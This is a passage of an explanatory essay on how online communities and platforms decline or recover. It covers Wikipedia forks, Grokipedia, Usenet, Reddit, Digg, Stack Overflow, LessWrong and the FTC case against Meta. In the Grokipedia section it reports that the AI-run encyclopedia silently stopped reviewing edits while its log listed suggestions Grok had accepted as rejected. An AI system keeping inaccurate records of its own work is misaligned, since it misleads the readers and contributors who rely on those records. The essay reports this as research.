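In February 2002 Wikipedia still belonged to Bomis, a web company that Wales ran, and Sanger was its only paid editor. Bomis was short of money, and Sanger mentioned on a mailing list that advertising might pay for his job. Edgar Enyedy and other contributors to the small Spanish edition objected, copied its articles to a server at the University of Seville, and continued the project as Enciclopedia Libre. That summer Wales announced that Wikipedia would never carry commercial advertising, and the site moved from a .com to a .org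 address.

Enyedy later gave the fork much of the credit for Wikipedia's decision not to run ads. But he had led the fork, and plenty of English-language contributors also disliked the idea of ads, so Wales might have made the same decision anyway. The fork also hurt Wikipedia's Spanish edition, which stagnated and was smaller than Enciclopedia Libre for more than a year before overtaking it again.

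The threat was strong because the Spanish edition was young and had few readers to keep its writers loyal, and the licence made its articles very easy to move. A fork of English Wikipedia today would start with millions of articles but hardly any visitors.

The owner of Wikitravel, a travel guide that anyone could edit, ignored the threat of a fork and lost many of its volunteers. Internet Brands bought the site in 2006 and put ads on it. Some German-speaking volunteers left that year and founded Wikivoyage. In 2012 most of the active English-language volunteers decided to follow, complaining about ads and neglected software, and the Wikimedia Foundation agreed to host the fork. Internet Brands sued two of the volunteers, and the parties settled in early 2013. Wikitravel kept its name and, for some time, its place in search results. The fork did not make Internet Brands behave better, but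 it gave readers and writers a version without ads.

A fork can also be worse than the original. Prospect describes Ruwiki as a pro-Russian fork of Wikipedia that uses material from the Great Russian Encyclopedia, a successor to the Soviet one. Wikipedia's licence protects contributors from an owner who wants to sell ads, but it also lets anyone copy the articles and slant them.

### Lost newcomers and a captured edition

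Wikipedia's worst problems have come from its own volunteers. The number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia passed 50,000 in 2007 and fell to about 30,000 by 2014. In "The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System", Aaron Halfaker and colleagues (2013) tried to find out why. They judged by hand whether newcomers made their first edits in good faith, then checked what happened to those edits and whether the newcomers stayed.

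Well-meaning newcomers were still arriving at Wikipedia, but experienced editors and their automated tools were rejecting more of their work, and those whose edits were removed were less likely to return. The rules had also become harder for newcomers to change. Volunteers had built these defences around 2006 to cope with vandalism as Wikipedia became popular. The defences protected the accuracy of articles but drove away people Wikipedia needed to write future ones. The evidence is observational, and people may also have left because the easy articles already existed. But this explanation doesn't involve a rival or an owner looking for profit.

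The Croatian edition failed more seriously. "The Case of Croatian Wikipedia", an evaluation published by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021, found that a small group of administrators with far-right views had controlled the edition for about a decade. They blocked contributors who disagreed and played down the crimes of the Ustaša, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Their article on Jasenovac, where the regime murdered tens of thousands of people, presented it largely as a labour camp. Croatia's education minister warned students against the site in 2013, but the group kept control for years afterwards.

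Every edit and citation was public throughout. These safeguards work only if enough independent people use them, and the administrators were driving those people out. Some went to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which Croatian speakers can read easily. Moving was easy, but it left fewer opponents to vote against the administrators. Recovery began in 2020, when volunteers, including some from outside the edition, used the site's records to show that members of the group were each running several accounts. Croatian editors then voted to remove the leading administrators from their posts.

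### Knol and Baidu Baike

Google opened its own encyclopedia, Knol, in July 2008. Authors signed their articles, decided who could edit them and could take a share of the advertising revenue. Several people could write about the same subject, and readers had to find the best article themselves. Knol therefore had more internal competition than Wikipedia, where contributors have to agree on a single article. Signing articles should give experts a reason to protect their reputations, but people also used Knol to post copied text and promote products, and visitors from a search engine could not easily tell an expert from a marketer. Google closed Knol in 2012. It had started seven years after Wikipedia, so it might have failed even with better articles.

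Baidu, China's largest search company, had more success with Baidu Baike, which it opened in April 2006 while the Chinese government was blocking Wikipedia. Registered users write the articles, and Baidu reviews their changes before publishing them. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu (2011) found that Chinese Wikipedia's contributors outside mainland China, who could still reach the site, reduced their contributions by 43 percent on average after the block removed so many of their readers. A government that blocks an encyclopedia can therefore also weaken it for readers elsewhere. The current block on Wikipedia dates from April 2019, according to Pew Research Center.

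Baidu Baike now has many times more articles than Chinese Wikipedia, but it must follow Chinese censorship rules. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) trained the same kind of language software on each encyclopedia. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative adjectives than the software trained on Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu Baike had a domestic competitor, Hudong, but the same censors controlled both, so competition between them could not restore the censored material.

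### Grokipedia

On October 27, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model, Grok, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considered politically biased. Readers cannot edit it, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok reviews.

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded almost all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days of its launch. About 56 percent carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and many of the others were also close to Wikipedia's versions. One article without the notice, on an Indian power station, had the same grammatical error in its first lines as Wikipedia's. Some rewriting helped readers. Wikipedia's article on the actress Ellen David listed her films in one long sentence, which Grok replaced with a readable summary and a table. But the articles without the notice were 13 times as likely as their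 Wikipedia counterparts to cite a source that Wikipedia's volunteers have blacklisted. Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation, but a separate set of reliability ratings also favoured Wikipedia.

In a later comparison, Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 heavily edited subjects in September 2026 and used AI models to sort almost 600,000 citations by type.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
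|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Share of citations to news reporting | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Share of citations to academic work | 27% | about 10% |

Posts, personal blogs and similar material from users made up 4.9 times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's. At launch, however, academic websites were more common among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. The earlier study counted websites across the whole encyclopedia, while the later one classified individual works, including books, cited in popular articles. Source type is also only a rough guide to quality, since a government statistic can be better evidence than a weak journal article.

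There is less evidence on accuracy itself. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that researchers generated from a language model's memory, and compares it with Grokipedia by checking individual claims. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but its rate of false claims was more than twice that of the researchers' encyclopedia. Its share of true claims was 6.9 percentage points lower when checked against Wikipedia and 2.9 points lower when checked against the wider web. The smaller gap on the web suggests that the choice of reference matters, since a check against Wikipedia counts against Grokipedia wherever the two disagree, even if Grokipedia is right. The study doesn't show whether Grokipedia is more or less accurate than Wikipedia.

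The political differences between Wikipedia and Grokipedia are smaller than the publicity suggested. Philipp Eibl and colleagues compared the two on six divisive subjects, including abortion and gun control. Bayer and Mitchsavl (2026) report in *To wiki, perchance to groki* that both leaned left overall, with Grokipedia slightly to the right of Wikipedia. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* describes a similar shift in the news outlets that Grokipedia cites.

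Bias that comes from a model is harder to contest than bias that comes from volunteers. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article had changed between April 24 and early August. In their sample, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision, including requests to record that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public in June. The log listed many older suggestions as rejected, although Grok had accepted them and some of the changes were still in the articles. Grokipedia began processing suggestions again in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Contributors could not have forked the project in the meantime the way the Spanish volunteers forked theirs, because they had mostly contributed suggestions to a machine.

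Grokipedia's arrival also offers a rare look at how a new rival affects Wikipedia. At launch, only about 170,000 of Wikipedia's 1.4 million biographies had a Grokipedia counterpart. The economists Tin Cheuk Leung and Koleman Strumpf, whose paper Bayer reviewed, compared these with similar biographies that had none. Those with a counterpart gained views and human edits, and the gain in edits was larger where Grokipedia's version was less like Wikipedia's. People may have used one encyclopedia to correct the other, or the publicity may have sent them to both. The data cover only three weeks of unusual attention, and more edits do not always make a better article. Still, the result does not support the idea that a rival immediately drives volunteers away.

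Grokipedia has not taken much of the audience either. Beutler Ink's *Election day on the horizon for WMF union* puts it at 6 to 8 million views a month, compared with 9.8 billion page views for English Wikipedia in July 2026.

### Fewer readers and a rule against AI text

Search engines and chatbots that use Wikipedia's articles to answer questions are a bigger threat to its audience. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* reported that human page views were 8 percent lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that visits fell 23 percent from 2022 to 2025. An article in The Signpost (2026) cites that estimate but suggests that AI is probably not the main cause and that young people were already moving from articles to short posts and videos. Bots accounted for more than 88 billion page views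 in 2025.

Fewer visits do not make existing articles worse. However, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's worry that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors. The number of regular editors on English Wikipedia had recovered to around 40,000 in recent years, so the loss of readers has not yet caused a collapse like the one after 2007. If it does, readers may notice only slowly, as articles go out of date.

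AI has also made it much easier to submit bad articles. On March 20, 2026, after months of complaints that machine-written text was overwhelming them, English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles. The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Contributors may still use AI to suggest small corrections to their own prose and, under separate guidance, to translate articles from other editions. The German edition adopted a broader ban, which almost two-thirds of voters supported (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

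Enforcing the rule is difficult. In one test that Bayer and Mitchsavl describe, detectors trained for the task recognized machine-written Wikipedia text with 78 percent average accuracy, and general-purpose detectors with 58 percent. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Commercial detectors may do better, but volunteers who rely on a poor detector will delete honest newcomers' work along with machine-written text. Wikipedia lost many editors after 2007 because newcomers' work was deleted.

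## Why did some online forums last while others declined?

Wikipedia's trouble with newcomers had a precedent on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that began in 1980. No company owned Usenet, and most of its groups had no moderators, so order depended on people learning the customs. Every September, a new class of university students got internet access and irritated the regulars for a few weeks, until they learned the customs or left. Then America Online (AOL), a popular internet provider, opened Usenet to its customers. Newcomers began arriving all year, faster than anyone could teach them, and the regulars called this period the "Eternal September".

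AOL's arrival on Usenet is thin evidence that growth destroys forums, though people often cite it as proof. Researchers do not even agree on the date, which is September 1993 in *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) and 1994 in *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, 2016). Much of the testimony comes from regulars who disliked the newcomers. Usenet also had other problems. In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers advertised their immigration services in thousands of groups at once, and other spammers followed. Web forums later gave people something easier to use.

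### Votes, fees and strict rules

Slashdot, a technology news site that Rob Malda started in 1997, came to rely on its readers to moderate comments. At first Malda and a few helpers judged the comments. When there were too many to handle, he wrote software that picked regular readers and gave each of them five points to use within a few days. A point raises or lowers a comment's score, which runs from −1 to 5. Readers choose the lowest score they want to see, so bad comments stay on the site but most people never see them.

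Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick studied this system in 2004. Users mostly thought the scores were fair, and the scores separated good comments from bad ones. But much of a conversation could pass before moderators found the best and worst comments, and they often overlooked comments posted late. When a score was unfair, another moderator corrected it only about half the time.

Hacker News, which the start-up investor Y Combinator opened in 2007, also relies on votes, but new members cannot vote comments down until their own posts have received enough upvotes. Y Combinator also pays for moderators, which it can afford to do because the forum brings the firm attention from programmers and founders and does not need to make money from advertising. Members have long complained that the site is turning into Reddit, which its guidelines call "a semi-noob illusion, as old as the hills". The site is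 still busy. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, a single discussion there in October 2026 drew around 700 comments.

MetaFilter, a general discussion site that Matt Haughey started in 1999, stopped accepting new members for long periods because it could not handle them. In November 2004 it began charging a one-time fee of five dollars to join. The fee is small for someone who wants to take part but adds up for a spammer who needs hundreds of accounts.

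Most of MetaFilter's income came from ads shown to visitors from search engines, so the fee did not protect it. In November 2012 a change in Google's rankings cut the site's traffic by about 40 percent, and in 2014 Haughey laid off some of the moderators. Members had not left for a rival, and the discussions had not suddenly got worse. Donations from members helped the site survive, though it was much smaller.

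AskHistorians is stricter than any of these. It is one of Reddit's many thousands of forums, called subreddits, and volunteers run it. Its moderators delete answers that are short, speculative or out of line with current scholarship, and they ban questions about the past 20 years. Few readers can judge an answer about Byzantine taxes, so the moderators check quality for them. The strict rules also leave many questions unanswered, and visitors often open a popular discussion to find nearly everything in it removed.

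Any barrier also keeps out people who would have helped. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) studied 136 wikis (websites that readers can edit) that suddenly made contributors log in. Both good and bad contributions fell, and most of the lost ones were good. A five-dollar fee is a higher barrier than a free account. But a forum that wants conversation among people who know one another may lose less from a barrier than a wiki that wants as many small corrections as possible.

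### Does growth ruin forums?

Reddit used to subscribe every new user automatically to a list of default forums. When the company added a forum to the list, its membership rose sharply, whether or not it had been growing before. This lets researchers study the effects of growth separately from its usual causes.

One of these forums was NoSleep, where people write horror stories and commenters must treat every story as true, so even "nice story" breaks the rules. NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers when Reddit made it a default in May 2014, and that number doubled in less than a month. Kiene and colleagues interviewed twelve people from the forum, who thought it had handled the growth well. They credited its dozen or so moderators, who used a private forum to agree on how to apply the rules. Ordinary members hid comments that spoiled the illusion by voting them down, and software caught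 the simplest violations and limited each writer to one story a day.

This made the forum worse for some members. The moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable by explicitly banning demons and vampires, and one established writer contributed less out of frustration. Others found the comments stilted. Only one of the twelve participants described themselves as a former member, so the researchers warn that they may have heard mainly from people who were not bothered by the growth.

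Lin and colleagues studied the same question using more than 45 million comments from ten forums that became defaults in 2013 and 2014. The average comment score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by about a third of a point in the first six months, but over the following year it was about a third of a point higher than before the change. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the forums' language did not drift towards that of the rest of Reddit. Scores were higher in months when moderators deleted an unusually large share of comments.

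These results are evidence against the idea that rapid growth always ruins a forum, but votes are an imperfect measure of quality. A comment can collect more votes because more people read it. The newcomers were also voting, so if they liked comments that older members hated, the average could rise while older members left. The researchers suggest that newcomers may have drowned out older members' complaints.

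The surge was also smaller than the subscriber numbers suggest. In NoSleep, the number of people commenting each month jumped at first but grew by only 8 percent over the next year, so most new subscribers did no more than read. AOL's customers on Usenet, by contrast, had chosen to be there. Reddit's administrators also picked which forums to promote and presumably avoided badly run ones. All ten forums were already fairly large, and *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) cites research that sudden growth disrupts small communities more than large ones.

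Users' impressions of decline can also mislead. Many people on Reddit believed that it was getting worse, and *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) looked for signs of this in comments from 2007 to 2014. The average comment had become shorter, but among users who joined in the same year, comments grew longer over time after an early drop. The overall average fell because each year's newcomers wrote shorter comments than the previous year's, and there were more and more of them. Length is only a rough sign of effort, and a reader who wants long comments is worse off whatever the reason for the drop.

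Large forums often keep their quality by becoming less friendly. In *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), Reddit users explained that small forums can manage with a few rules because members correct one another, but large ones need strict moderators. The music forum r/Indieheads limits how often people can post and bans some kinds of homemade material, which keeps its feed good but shuts out amateur performances and chat. People who want those can join another subreddit without leaving the first, so in this case competition between forums gives users more variety, and switching takes almost no effort.

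The evidence from wikis is gloomier. In the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated the study of Wikipedia's lost editors on 769 large wikis that the company Wikia hosted between 2002 and 2010. Activity in the average wiki grew, levelled off and declined several years later. Members also rejected more of the newcomers' edits, and newcomers became less likely to stay. A University of Washington article (2025) describes similar life cycles across many kinds of collaborative project, with the decline starting after five to seven years.

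In the announcement of a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Hill argues that newcomers keep arriving but the community becomes less open to them. He thinks this may be a rational choice. A young wiki needs contributors and has little to lose from a bad edit, but an established one has years of work to protect. If so, a community could decline simply because it has matured, as in Krugman's model.

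The wiki study counts contributors and contributions, so it does not show that the articles got worse. Newcomers may also do less harm to forums than to wikis, because a bad post drops out of view within days, while a bad edit damages an article that others have spent years on.

### Why did users leave Digg but not Reddit?

Digg, which Kevin Rose started in 2004, let users submit links and vote them onto a front page that could send a website thousands of visitors. By 2010, people were increasingly finding links on Facebook and Twitter. Digg responded on August 25 with a redesign, version 4, that let users follow people and publishers much as they did on Twitter and let publishers post their own stories automatically. The redesign also removed the button for voting a story down, and the new site often crashed.

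Angry users voted links to Reddit onto Digg's front page. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of the rival site, accused Digg of "cobbling together features from more popular sites". Farquhar (2026), in *Digg v4 and lessons not learned*, writes that Digg lost 90 percent of its value and its users within six weeks. This probably overstates the speed of the decline, since the measurement firm Hitwise recorded a fall of about a quarter in American visits in the first few weeks. But Digg never recovered, and in 2012 Betaworks bought its name and website for a reported $500,000.

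Competition pushed Digg into copying its rivals at the expense of its own users, which is roughly what the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. It also gave those users somewhere to go, because Reddit already did the same job with many of the same links. Most people on Digg had no close friends or long archives there to lose.

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge outside apps for access to its data. Christian Selig, who had built Apollo, a popular Reddit app, estimated that the charges would come to about $20 million a year and closed the app. On June 12, moderators closed more than 8,000 of Reddit's forums to the public in protest. Reddit exempted certain moderation and accessibility tools from the charges and warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their forums closed. Most forums reopened within weeks.

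Some of the protesters moved to Lemmy, a network of independently run forums that works much like Reddit, but it gained only tens of thousands of active users. Reddit reported 73 million daily users at the end of 2023 and 116 million in the third quarter of 2025.

People who left Reddit would have lost much more than people who left Digg. According to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), the average subreddit had between about 3,100 and 4,100 active users throughout the 2010s, and Reddit grew by adding more subreddits. A new site can copy one busy front page, but it cannot easily supply thousands of small groups, each with years of old discussions. A group is also only useful elsewhere if most of its members move together. Wikitravel's volunteers had copied their articles and left, but Reddit's moderators could not take their forums with them because Reddit controlled each forum's name and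 membership.

Digg also changed its site for everyone at once, while most Reddit users already used the company's own website or app and saw no change. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of this difference from the effect of switching costs. The number of users is also a poor measure of whether Reddit's forums are as good as they were. Many moderators had relied on the outside apps, and if moderators now catch less spam or misinformation, readers would have trouble noticing.

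Digg then tried to come back as a rival to Reddit. Rose and Ohanian, former rivals themselves, bought it in March 2025 and opened a new version to the public in January 2026. The company closed the site two months later and laid off much of its staff. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed the large number of automated accounts, which he said had made the votes untrustworthy, and the difficulty of drawing people away from platforms they already used. In August, Farquhar wrote that Digg existed "really in name only".

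The relaunch shows that discontent with a dominant forum is not enough to create a strong competitor. Reddit also has automated accounts, but it has moderators, spam filters and long-standing members in each forum. A new site has to build all of these while automated accounts are attacking it. If cheap AI has made such attacks worse, it may protect established forums from competition, even those that have treated their users badly.

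### Stack Overflow's questions

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, tried to build an archive in which each problem appears only once. Members vote on answers and close questions that repeat old ones. This produced very useful pages, but many beginners found the site hostile. Posting fell for years before AI assistants arrived, from about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024).

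In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number fell to about 40,000. To estimate how much of this drop ChatGPT caused, the three researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not easily access ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Stack Overflow's activity fell by 25 percent relative to these sites. The true effect may have been larger, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too.

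Cornelißen gives the latest monthly counts of new questions, from the site's public data:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the real fall is probably even steeper.

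None of this shows that the remaining posts are bad. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in the votes posts received in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes several studies that found newer questions longer, harder or better documented. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 sampled Python questions. Over the three years after the release, the share of basic questions fell to 6.7 percent from an average of 33 percent before it, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent.

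Stack Overflow is gaining far fewer hard questions than it used to, even though they make up a larger share of new questions. If the Python figures held for the whole site, it received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 (15 percent of 109,120) and about 2,200 in December 2025 (53.8 percent of 4,166).

Answers are harder to assess because they depend on experts willing to write them. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

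Earlier studies differed on who was leaving. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that newer users were the most likely to stop asking questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts. Part of the difference may be that the first study measured experience by account age and the second by number of earlier posts. Another possibility is that beginners left first and experts lost interest as fewer people needed their help.

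Burtch and colleagues also examined Reddit's forums for programmers and found no decline by March 2023. They think people go to Reddit partly for company, and that a chatbot replaces company less well than it replaces answers. Their data end less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, so the forums may have declined since. Still, the contrast suggests that a forum is better protected from a new rival if its members value one another as well as the information.

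ChatGPT's early advantage over Stack Overflow was in qualities users could see right away. It answered within seconds and didn't close questions as duplicates. Samia Kabir and colleagues (2024) checked its answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found errors in 52 percent. People in their experiment still preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time, and they overlooked its mistakes 39 percent of the time. Today's models are far better at programming, so these results are a poor guide to their current accuracy, but the study shows that a rival can win users before it is reliable.

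Each programmer who asks an AI assistant may be better off, but the answer stays in a private chat, where nobody else can find it, correct it or add that it no longer works. Stack Overflow's answers also helped train the models that replaced it, and the company now presents this role as its future. In a reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it argues that its knowledge has not disappeared and that developers still come to verify what AI tells them. In its latest survey, 64 percent of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. But people who have stopped using the site are unlikely to answer its surveys, and its archive will become less useful as software changes.

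### How LessWrong came back

LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and, increasingly, artificial intelligence, declined without a scandal or an owner seeking profit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, on software adapted from Reddit's. Over the next few years, its best-known writers left for Facebook and their own blogs, where they could control the comments. The best writers also leave first in Zhang's model. But LessWrong's writers scattered, so readers had to follow many sites to keep up. Meanwhile, one user ran a series of fake accounts to vote down opponents, and the volunteers maintaining the ageing software struggled to stop it.

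In September 2017 a small team led by Oliver Habryka opened a test version of a new LessWrong site, which replaced the old one in March 2018 and kept its archive. Writers got their own blog pages on the forum, and those with enough votes could moderate comments on their posts. Established members' votes counted for more, which made fake accounts less useful. Writers could also keep an outside blog and have its posts copied to LessWrong. Facebook had used this arrangement, called multi-homing, to draw people away from MySpace, and LessWrong used it to win people back from newer rivals.

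The main evidence of recovery is the team's own charts, which show posts, comments and votes falling after a peak in the early 2010s and rising again after the relaunch. The team funds the site largely through donations, so it has a reason to present its record well, but the posts are public and anyone can count them. Interest in AI also grew over the same period, particularly after 2022, which would have helped almost any forum on the subject.

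Activity doesn't measure the quality of posts, and the best evidence on quality comes from the forum's members. Since 2019 they have voted each year on the best posts from an earlier year, which leaves time for someone to find mistakes in a post that was exciting when it appeared. But the voters are judging their own community's writing, and no outsider has compared the forum's accuracy before and after 2018.

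LessWrong had a surge of newcomers in early 2023, when ChatGPT brought in people who wanted to discuss AI but did not know the forum's customs. The site's team raised its standards for new members, began limiting how often people with poorly rated comments could post, and now reads newcomers' first contributions before they appear.

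## Did social networks get worse as rivals disappeared?

Doctorow's leading example of enshittification is Facebook, whose users lose touch with friends if they leave. Facebook had dozens of rivals in the mid-2000s, but most were gone by 2014. Then the short-video app TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and quickly took users' time away from Facebook.

### Privacy while MySpace was a rival

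*The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) argues that Facebook protected its users' privacy while it had rivals and stopped once they had gone. It treats privacy as part of the quality of a free service. In 2006 MySpace had about 100 million users and Facebook had 12 million. Anyone could join MySpace, profiles were public by default, and the press blamed this openness for crimes against teenagers. Facebook at first accepted only people with a university email address, and showed their profiles only to friends and classmates. Its 2004 privacy policy promised, "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information." Cookies are small files that a website leaves on a visitor's computer. A company whose code runs on many websites can use them to follow people from one site to another.

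In November 2007, when MySpace still had twice as many users, Facebook launched Beacon, which showed users' activity on other websites, such as film rentals, to their friends. A petition against it gathered 50,000 signatures within days, and the retailer Overstock pulled out. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, apologized within a month and let people turn Beacon off, and the company later closed it. In 2009 Facebook promised its users a vote on future changes to its privacy policy.

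By late 2012 Facebook had more than a billion users and had sold shares to the public. It proposed to abolish the votes, and 88 percent of those who took part objected. But only about 589,000 people voted, far short of the 30 percent of users the rules required, so Facebook went ahead. In June 2014, as Google was closing its own social network, Orkut, Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other websites to target ads. It could see this browsing through its Like buttons, which millions of websites had installed. For years the company had said it did not use the buttons for advertising.

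MySpace also made its site worse for users, but they could still switch to a rival. In 2006 it signed a $900 million advertising deal with Google, which its co-founder Chris DeWolfe later said had led it to crowd its pages with ads. By 2008 it had stopped growing.

### Other explanations for the loss of privacy

Srinivasan's history suggests that competition only partly protected privacy. In 2007 the security researcher Stefan Berteau found that Beacon sent Facebook information even about people who had clicked "No, Thanks" or had logged out. Arnold Roosendaal, a Dutch researcher, later found that Like buttons tracked people who did not have a Facebook account. Facebook called this a bug. So while Facebook still had rivals, it was already collecting data that it had said it did not collect. Users had noticed Beacon because a pop-up window told them about it. Competition may have restrained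 visible tracking but done little about the rest.

Facebook had also matured by 2014, with new shareholders and a huge audience that it had not yet fully turned into revenue. In Krugman's model, a network at this stage exploits its users whether or not its rivals have left. Tracking had also become common in online advertising, where companies with better data can charge more for ads. Competition for advertisers therefore gave Facebook a reason to track people, even as competition for users gave it a reason not to.

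Facebook still had some rivals in 2014. Twitter was independent, and Snapchat, whose messages vanish after a set time, was growing partly because it offered more privacy. Srinivasan accepts that privacy was not Facebook's only early attraction, and that people also joined because of its design, its use of real names and its launch in universities. A BloombergQuint column, *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*, called Srinivasan's reading of the history selective, although not inaccurate. The sequence fits Doctorow's account, but Facebook grew older, needed more revenue and lost rivals within the same few years, so the effects are hard to separate.

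### Does Meta still have a monopoly?

The FTC sued Facebook, now called Meta, in December 2020, arguing that the company had illegally kept a monopoly by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, 2025).

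The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and MeWe, a small network, because people use these apps to keep up with friends. Judge Boasberg decided that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market. In that larger market, Meta accounts for about 30 percent of the time Americans spend on these apps, or 54 percent without YouTube. Under earlier court decisions, even 54 percent was too low for a monopoly.

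He relied heavily on evidence about what people do when an app becomes costly or unavailable. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds. People who cut back on Facebook moved more of that time to YouTube than to any other app, followed by Instagram and TikTok. List also studied India, which banned TikTok in 2020. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook. Use had not changed in a weighted average of other countries that had matched India before the ban.

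These results show that the apps compete for people's time, but not that someone who leaves Facebook can find the same friends on TikTok.

### Are more ads a worse service?

The FTC also argued that Meta had made its apps worse, partly by showing more ads. Ad load in Facebook's mobile feed tripled from 2014 to 2022. Boasberg accepted that people dislike ads but thought the dislike was mild. Facebook shows no ads to a small group of users, and they spend only 7 percent more time on it than others do. Pandora's listeners tolerated radio ads about as well. In Europe, where regulators require Meta to offer its apps without ads, fewer than one user in 10,000 had bought the ad-free subscription, which cost €5.99 a month on the web.

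Boasberg also found that the ads had improved, since people had become more likely to buy something after seeing one. He reasoned that Meta must already have been showing as many ads as users would tolerate, so it could add more only by making them better. But a platform can also add more ads when its users have fewer alternatives, as in the simple model of advertising. His reasoning works only if Facebook's earlier ad load was what competition would have produced.

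Facebook had been withholding ads from a random 0.5 percent of users since 2013, which allowed economists to measure how ads affect Facebook's value to users. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people, some from this group and some who saw ads. They offered participants money to give up Facebook for a month and carried out some of the offers, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

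The median user wanted about $32 to give up Facebook for a month, with no significant difference between people who saw ads and people who didn't. The study was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18, or about 10 percent. Either ads bother people little, or they help people find products enough to make up for the annoyance.

Several of the researchers worked at Meta. They surveyed people who still used Facebook, so they may have missed some who had left because of ads. More importantly, the users without ads still had the same app, with a feed the company had designed to hold their attention and a system that collected data about them. The study is good evidence against the idea that ads themselves ruined Facebook, but it cannot test Harris's claim that advertising makes companies build more addictive products.

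### What the court left open

In Meta's surveys, users have become less likely to say that the company cares about them or is good for the world. Boasberg gave this little weight because the ratings mostly followed news coverage. They rose when Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his wealth, and fell furthest after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. But most people can learn about a privacy failure only from the news, so some of these changes were reactions to the quality of the service.

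Boasberg concluded that Meta's apps had improved continuously, and found it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer the versions from ten years earlier. He acknowledged that a service can improve and still be worse than it would have been with more competition, but said that direct proof of this is elusive. He required the FTC to show that Meta has a monopoly now, so he did not decide whether it had one in the years when Srinivasan says privacy declined.

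The FTC gave notice of its appeal in January 2026. In its opening brief, it argued that the judge should have considered the market as it was when the agency sued in 2020 (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting the appeal (Texas and other states, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.). Meta replied in August, stressing how few of the posts people now see come from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October, the FTC was still pressing for the case to resume (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

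### How TikTok changed Facebook and Instagram

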